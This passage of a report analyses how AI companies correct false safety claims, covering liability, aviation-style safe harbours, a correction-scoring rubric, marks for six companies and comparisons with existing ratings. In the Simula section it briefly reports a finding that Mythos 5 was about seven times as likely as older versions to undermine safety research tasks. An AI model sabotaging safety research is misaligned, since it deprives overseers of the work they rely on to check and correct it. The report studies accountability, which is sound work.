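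### Accuracy or silence

Supporters of liability can point out that without it, a company that hides an error risks only its reputation. The threat of a fine or lawsuit gives the company's lawyers a reason to ask for evidence before it publishes a claim, and it helps employees who want to delay a launch so that a test can be repeated. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers, which makes a known falsehood harder to hide.

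The usual objection to a ban on false statements is that companies can comply by saying less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* warns that the ban gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. SB 53 does require large developers to publish their assessments and results, but only as "summaries". A company might comply by writing that it tested for biological risks and found them acceptable, which is much harder to disprove than a specific figure such as 98%.

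Some evidence from the stock market supports this objection. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) studied listed companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures. It found no sign that the companies disclosed more or better information afterwards, and some evidence that they disclosed less. The study covers companies that had already been sued, so it doesn't show how the threat of a suit affects companies that haven't been.

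Legal risk may also discourage companies from checking their claims. The FTC plans to ask the evaluator METR for information, according to Brinsa. A company that knows a regulator may read an evaluator's files has a reason to ask for fewer reviews or put less in writing. But if regulators could never see those files, they would have to rely on the company's own account of what it knew.

Liability can discourage corrections if the law punishes a company as heavily for admitting an error as for being exposed. In the earlier base case, the company loses 2 if it admits the error and 10 if it is exposed, so it gains from admitting the error only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. A legal penalty of 5 in both cases raises those losses to 7 and 15, and the threshold to 47%. If the law waives the penalty for companies that come forward, the threshold falls to 13%, and the penalty then encourages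 admission.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from a penalty if they meet certain conditions. Aviation has used one since the 1970s. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to a system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The pilot must report within ten days and not have broken a rule in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or aircraft accidents.

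Such protection can greatly increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark began letting air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from minor events that nobody had bothered or dared to report. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, which is a better guide to how many serious incidents controllers had kept quiet about. This increase suggests that roughly two in three had gone unreported.

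The comparison supports the view that fear of punishment keeps people quiet, but confidential reports would not be enough to correct safety claims. A controller's report is useful if it reaches someone who can fix the procedure, but a company that publishes a wrong refusal rate keeps misleading customers until it corrects the figure publicly. A safe harbour for AI companies should therefore protect only those that tell the regulator and publish a marked correction with the old and new figures.

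Airlines can get similar protection for the company as a whole, but the record there is less encouraging. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and Southwest kept flying the planes for several days before it finished inspecting them. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. An AI company could abuse a safe harbour in the same way by admitting that a filter doesn't work and continuing to sell the unprotected model. It should lose the protection unless it also fixes the problem or stops relying on the filter.

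The good-faith exception in the state laws already protects companies from liability for honest mistakes, and a company doesn't have to do anything after publication to keep that protection. Legislators could make the exception lapse, leaving the company liable for the original claim, if it learns that the claim was materially wrong and does not correct it within, say, 14 days. To stop companies from responding with vaguer claims, legislators would also have to require transparency reports to include certain results, such as the number of test items and the failure rate.

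A deadline that starts only when a company discovers an error would still give it a reason not to look. The FAA's rule avoids this by starting the ten days when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation. Under the same wording, a company that ignored a customer's detailed report of a wrong refusal rate could not claim months later that it had just found out.

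## Judging and comparing companies' records

Regulators who want to reward honest correction need to know which companies practise it, as do customers and journalists comparing companies. Counting corrections can make the worse company look better, because a company that looks harder for errors and reports more of what it finds will have more publicly known errors.

The number of corrections that outsiders see depends on three things:

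visible corrections = errors × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose Company A has published 10 errors, detects 80% of them and discloses 90% of those it detects. Outsiders see 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2 corrections on average. Company B has published 30 errors, detects 30% and discloses 20% of those, so outsiders see 30 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.8 corrections. Company A has four times as many corrections despite having a third as many errors. It leaves 2.8 errors uncorrected, while Company B leaves 28.2, including 7.2 that its staff know about but haven't disclosed.

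A company's correction count can also rise over time because the company gets better at finding its errors. If Company B starts testing properly and detects 60% of its errors, its visible corrections double to 3.6 and its record looks worse.

To estimate a company's total errors from its corrections, outsiders need to check a sample of its results themselves. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose outside testers rerun a random half of each company's results and find 5 errors at Company A and 15 at Company B. On average, Company A will already have corrected 72% of the errors the testers find, and Company B only 6%. Dividing each company's visible corrections by that percentage gives an estimated total of 10 errors for Company A (7.2 / 0.72) and 30 for Company B (1.8 / 0.06).

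Real testers would need a much larger sample, because 6% of 15 is less than one error. They would also tend to find the same easy errors as the company, which would make the company look more thorough than it is.

A company can also make fewer errors by claiming very little. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared companies' published tests for dangerous abilities. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it could cite about 100 pages of the system card. Meta mentioned testing whether Llama 4 could help with chemical or biological weapons but gave no details of its methods. For R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the institute listed no tests of weapons knowledge, hacking, automated AI research or scheming. If DeepSeek has never corrected a safety claim about R1, the reason may be that it made very few.

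### What to look for

Readers can compare companies more fairly by looking at how each one handles the errors that come to light, rather than at how many corrections it makes. They can check the eight criteria below using published documents, saved copies and dated criticisms.

| Criterion | 2 marks | 1 mark | 0 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated changelog | Revised safety documents normally list their changes by date | Some do, or they have only a "last updated" date | The company revises documents without marking any changes |
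| Old versions kept | The company keeps dated old versions and links to them | It does this for some kinds of document | Old text disappears from its website |
| Material errors flagged | They come first in the notice, with the old text, the new text and the effect on conclusions | The notice lists them but leaves some of this out | The company changes material claims without a notice |
| Errors fixed whichever way they cut | Corrections that hurt the company come as quickly as those that help it | At least one known correction hurt it | All known corrections helped it |
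| Time to correct | Within 30 days in every known case, with at least three cases | Within 30 days in some cases | Never within 30 days |
| Credit to the finder | Notices normally give the finder's name or role | Some do | None of the known notices does |
| Notice where the claim first appeared | Everywhere the company made the claim, including launch posts | In some of those places | Only in a newer document |
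| Outside review | Evaluators with continuing inside access have published findings that the company could not veto | They have done so once, or have an agreement but no published findings yet | The company stayed out of a review that its rivals joined |

A company with a mixed record gets one mark. The 30 days start from the first known complaint, or from publication if there is none, because companies rarely say when they discovered an error.

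Anyone can collect most of this evidence by saving each document on the day it comes out, comparing it with the live version a month later, and logging public criticisms. The hardest criterion to check is where the notice appeared, because companies reuse tests. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reuses the refusal test from the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. If the test's scoring was wrong, xAI would need to put notices in all three cards.

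### Six companies compared

These marks reflect the evidence available in early December 2026. A question mark means that there is no good evidence either way.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated changelog | 2 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 | ? |
| Old versions kept | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| Material errors flagged | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | 1 | ? |
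| Errors fixed whichever way they cut | 2 | 1 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Time to correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Credit to the finder | 0 | 0 | ? | ? | 0 | ? |
| Notice where the claim first appeared | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 | ? |
| Outside review | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| Total out of 16 | 10 | 6 | 5 to 11 | 2 to 12 | 4 to 8 | 0 to 16 |

The lower end of each range counts a company's question marks as zero, and the upper end counts them as full credit. The ranges overlap so much that the table supports only the conclusion that Anthropic has a better record of correction than OpenAI or xAI. Google or Meta could be ahead of all three.

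Anthropic earns most of its marks for keeping changelogs, publishing changes that weakened its own safety case, and accepting METR's November assessment. It corrected its figure for the speed of an AI-run attack within a day but took about five months to clarify how it had trained Opus 4. Its changelogs don't credit whoever found the errors, and it is not known to have added notes to the older documents affected by its grading errors.

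OpenAI loses marks on four of the criteria because it changed the Astra launch page without flagging the changes. It gets credit for disclosing that graders had read its models' reasoning, because this contradicted an earlier claim. OpenAI would earn a second mark for outside review if one of its four embedded assessors published findings.

These two totals depend on some close decisions. A more generous judge might give OpenAI one mark for the dated PDF of its GPT-5.6 card and another for its new agreements with assessors, which would raise its total to 8. A stricter judge might take a mark from Anthropic for redacting so much of METR's evidence, which would lower its total to 9. With all three changes, Anthropic would still lead by one mark.

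Google dates its model cards, keeps old versions of its technical reports on a preprint server and took part in METR's joint review. It published the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card about two weeks after the first criticism. Google has three question marks because it is not known to have published a notice that a safety result in a model card was wrong. It may never have needed to, or it may have replaced a figure without anyone noticing.

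Meta has the most uncertain record of the five American companies. It earns a mark for the public edit history of its older Llama cards, but loses both marks for speed because the complaint about Llama 4's special version is still open. Its newer Muse models have much more documentation. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new safety framework in April, along with the first safety report on Muse Spark. By July, Meta had published two more reports on versions of the model.

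Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* opens without a changelog, which is reasonable if Meta hasn't changed it. But an error in it could easily spread, since Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that a version with longer reasoning "retains the same risk thresholds" as the original. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes an appendix on sample sizes and confidence intervals, which should help outsiders notice suspicious results.

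xAI's best evidence comes from a single document. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out on 12 August, and the company added a changelog five days later. The last of its six entries reports corrected results on four tests, including one on self-harm, one on hacking and one on honesty. This is a quick, dated admission that several safety results were wrong. But xAI gave neither the old nor the new figures in the entry, so readers can't tell whether the errors had flattered the model.

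xAI's older cards have dates in their web addresses, while the addresses for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 have codes instead. The company's website also has two files of the Grok 4.5 card. One might be an older version, which would earn xAI a mark, but nothing in the addresses tells a reader which came first.

xAI also seems to be giving safety less prominence in its cards. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, the company set out to assess the model's "safety profile", including misuse and loss of control. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, it wrote that the main purpose was to detail the model's capabilities. Meanwhile, some of the bad news about its models comes from a company that sells them. Microsoft's *Grok 4.20 Reasoning*, a page in its catalogue of models, reports that Microsoft's own tests found Grok 4.20 less safe than other models it had evaluated and offered. This earns xAI no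 marks because Microsoft was testing the model rather than reviewing xAI's claims, but a customer would certainly want to know about it.

There isn't enough evidence to grade DeepSeek. But it releases its models' weights, so outsiders can rerun a test on the exact version it described.

### What existing ratings measure

Several organisations already rate AI companies, but none of the main ratings gives marks for correcting false safety claims.

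*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover the data, computing and labour behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek were in a middle group that averaged 36. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives DeepSeek 32 points and puts xAI in joint last place with 14.

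A company could earn the point for "Change log", one of the 100 indicators, without ever having corrected a safety claim. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which explains Google's scores, the indicator requires a record of "new features, fixes, or performance improvements" in each version of a company's model. Google earned the point for release notes that list new features.

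The index also awards some points to companies for admitting that they lack a practice. A company that says it does nothing to reduce a model's risks after training can earn the point for disclosing its safeguards. This makes sense in an index of transparency, but it means the total doesn't measure safety. Google lost a point because it would not name the outside groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it said they had designed their own tests and written their reports independently. Without the names, readers can't ask the testers whether Google described their findings fairly.

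The index has a similar problem to counting corrections, because its scores depend partly on companies' effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not, so the researchers gathered its information themselves. The index also assessed models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

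The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader and more recent judgement of safety practices. The institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven experts graded the areas they knew best. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. The indicators that come closest to measuring correction cover how companies respond to major safety incidents, whether they report serious ones to governments, and whether outsiders review their safety tests.

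The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves and "must assume official reports are truthful". This could make the index unfair to companies that correct their errors. The experts can mark down a company that admits a safeguard was off for months, but if another company hides the same failure, they have to grade its original claim as though it were true. Experts may give credit for candour, but none of the index's indicators requires them to.

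The institute hopes the index will create reputational pressure for better practices. The index does attract publicity, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for instance, led with the index's finding that large companies had weakened their commitments. An indicator for corrections would put some of that pressure on companies that edit their claims without announcing it. The current edition uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so it covers neither Anthropic's disclosure about its contractor filters nor OpenAI's new reporting procedure.

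| Company | Correction marks out of 16 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | C+ | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 6 | C | Middle group |
| Google | 5 to 11 | C | Middle group |
| Meta | 2 to 12 | D+ | Middle group |
| xAI | 4 to 8 | F | Bottom group (14 points) |
| DeepSeek | 0 to 16 | F | Middle group (32 points) |

The published ratings put the last two companies in opposite order. DeepSeek has more than twice as many transparency points as xAI but a slightly lower safety score, partly because it has not published a safety framework. A company's rank depends heavily on what the rating measures, so a good grade in either one is weak evidence that the company will admit a mistake.

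Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a more detailed comparison by a Norwegian research institute. The institute's researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how open and checkable each was. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. But Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with rivals' models and about test questions that had leaked into the training data.

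Comparing successive cards can reveal problems that no changelog would show. The researchers noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. They also thought it had played down bad news by reporting a finding from Britain's AI institute beneath a reassuring headline. The institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Since the card included this finding, there was no false statement to correct. A company that corrects all its false statements can still present true results in a misleading way.

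The summary also shows that corrections can fail to reach even professional readers. Anthropic made its hidden safeguard visible on 11 June. Simula wrote the summary later, while the US government's order of 12 June was keeping the models offline, but the summary still describes a measure that works without notifying users and does not mention the change.

The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) compares how 13 organisations document what happens after they release a model. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) explains that the comparison includes whether they report incidents and violations of their policies. The partnership, a nonprofit coalition, warns that companies increasingly share information privately, which makes public reporting more important. The public would also not see a correction sent only to a regulator.

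The larger projects could copy a practice from a smaller one, AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), which rates Meta's public summary of its training data. AIAL, an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin, gives the date when Meta last updated the summary, the date of its own evaluation and a link to an archived copy. If Meta changes the summary again, readers will know which version the rating covers.

### Gaming the marks

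A company could hide a serious correction by listing it after trivial ones. Some changelogs already have this order, whatever the companies intended. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI lists the correction of wrong test results after new section numbers and clearer prose. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), two typos come first and an outside reviewer's revised findings come last. The 11 June changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 System Card* (2026) lists American spelling and formatting before the replacement of a safeguard.

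A company would not gain marks by adding trivial entries, because marks don't depend on the number of entries. To get full marks for flagging material errors, it would have to put them first and explain their effect. But it could still label a serious error as minor. Raters could guard against this by asking someone who hasn't seen the company's labels to classify a sample of the changes.

A subtler tactic is to admit a small error while hiding a serious one. Suppose a company announces that it overstated a refusal rate by two percentage points, but doesn't disclose that a filter was off for a month. Raters would give it a mark for a correction that hurt its image. If the filter failure comes out later, they should reconsider all the marks they gave the company for that period, and give the filter failure more weight than the refusal rate correction.

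A company could also avoid losing marks by making mostly vague claims, so raters should report the number of checkable safety claims next to the marks. A company with 14 marks and 300 checkable claims has shown much more than one with 14 marks and 10 such claims.

### Does this reward paperwork?

The objection is strong. Four of the eight criteria (the changelog, old versions, credit and where the notice appears) mainly measure record-keeping. OpenAI has 2 of the 8 marks available for these. If it hired a careful editor and earned the other 6, its total would rise from 6 to 12, and it would overtake Anthropic without finding any more errors.

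Raters can reduce the problem by reporting the other four criteria separately. On those, Anthropic has 6 marks out of 8 and OpenAI has 4. Google could have 2 to 6, Meta 1 to 5, and xAI 2 to 4. Anthropic still ranks above OpenAI, but xAI could now tie with OpenAI, and Google with Anthropic.

Record-keeping is still worth some marks, because people who relied on a wrong figure need a dated note to learn that it was wrong. But large companies can afford better records than small ones, so raters shouldn't assume that a small company with untidy documents is hiding something.

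High marks also don't mean that a company's models are safe. A company might get 16 marks while selling a dangerous model, provided it described the danger accurately and corrected its mistakes. The marks indicate how far to trust what a company publishes. If a company with 14 marks rates a risk as low, a reader has some reason to believe it, but should want to see an outside test if the same rating comes from a company with 3 marks.

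Researchers could test whether the marks deserve even that much trust by rerunning 200 published safety results from a company with 14 marks and 200 from a company with 4. If they found 6 uncorrected errors at the first company and 24 at the second, the marks would be a useful guide. If they found about 15 at each, the marks would measure tidiness, and readers would do better to ignore them.
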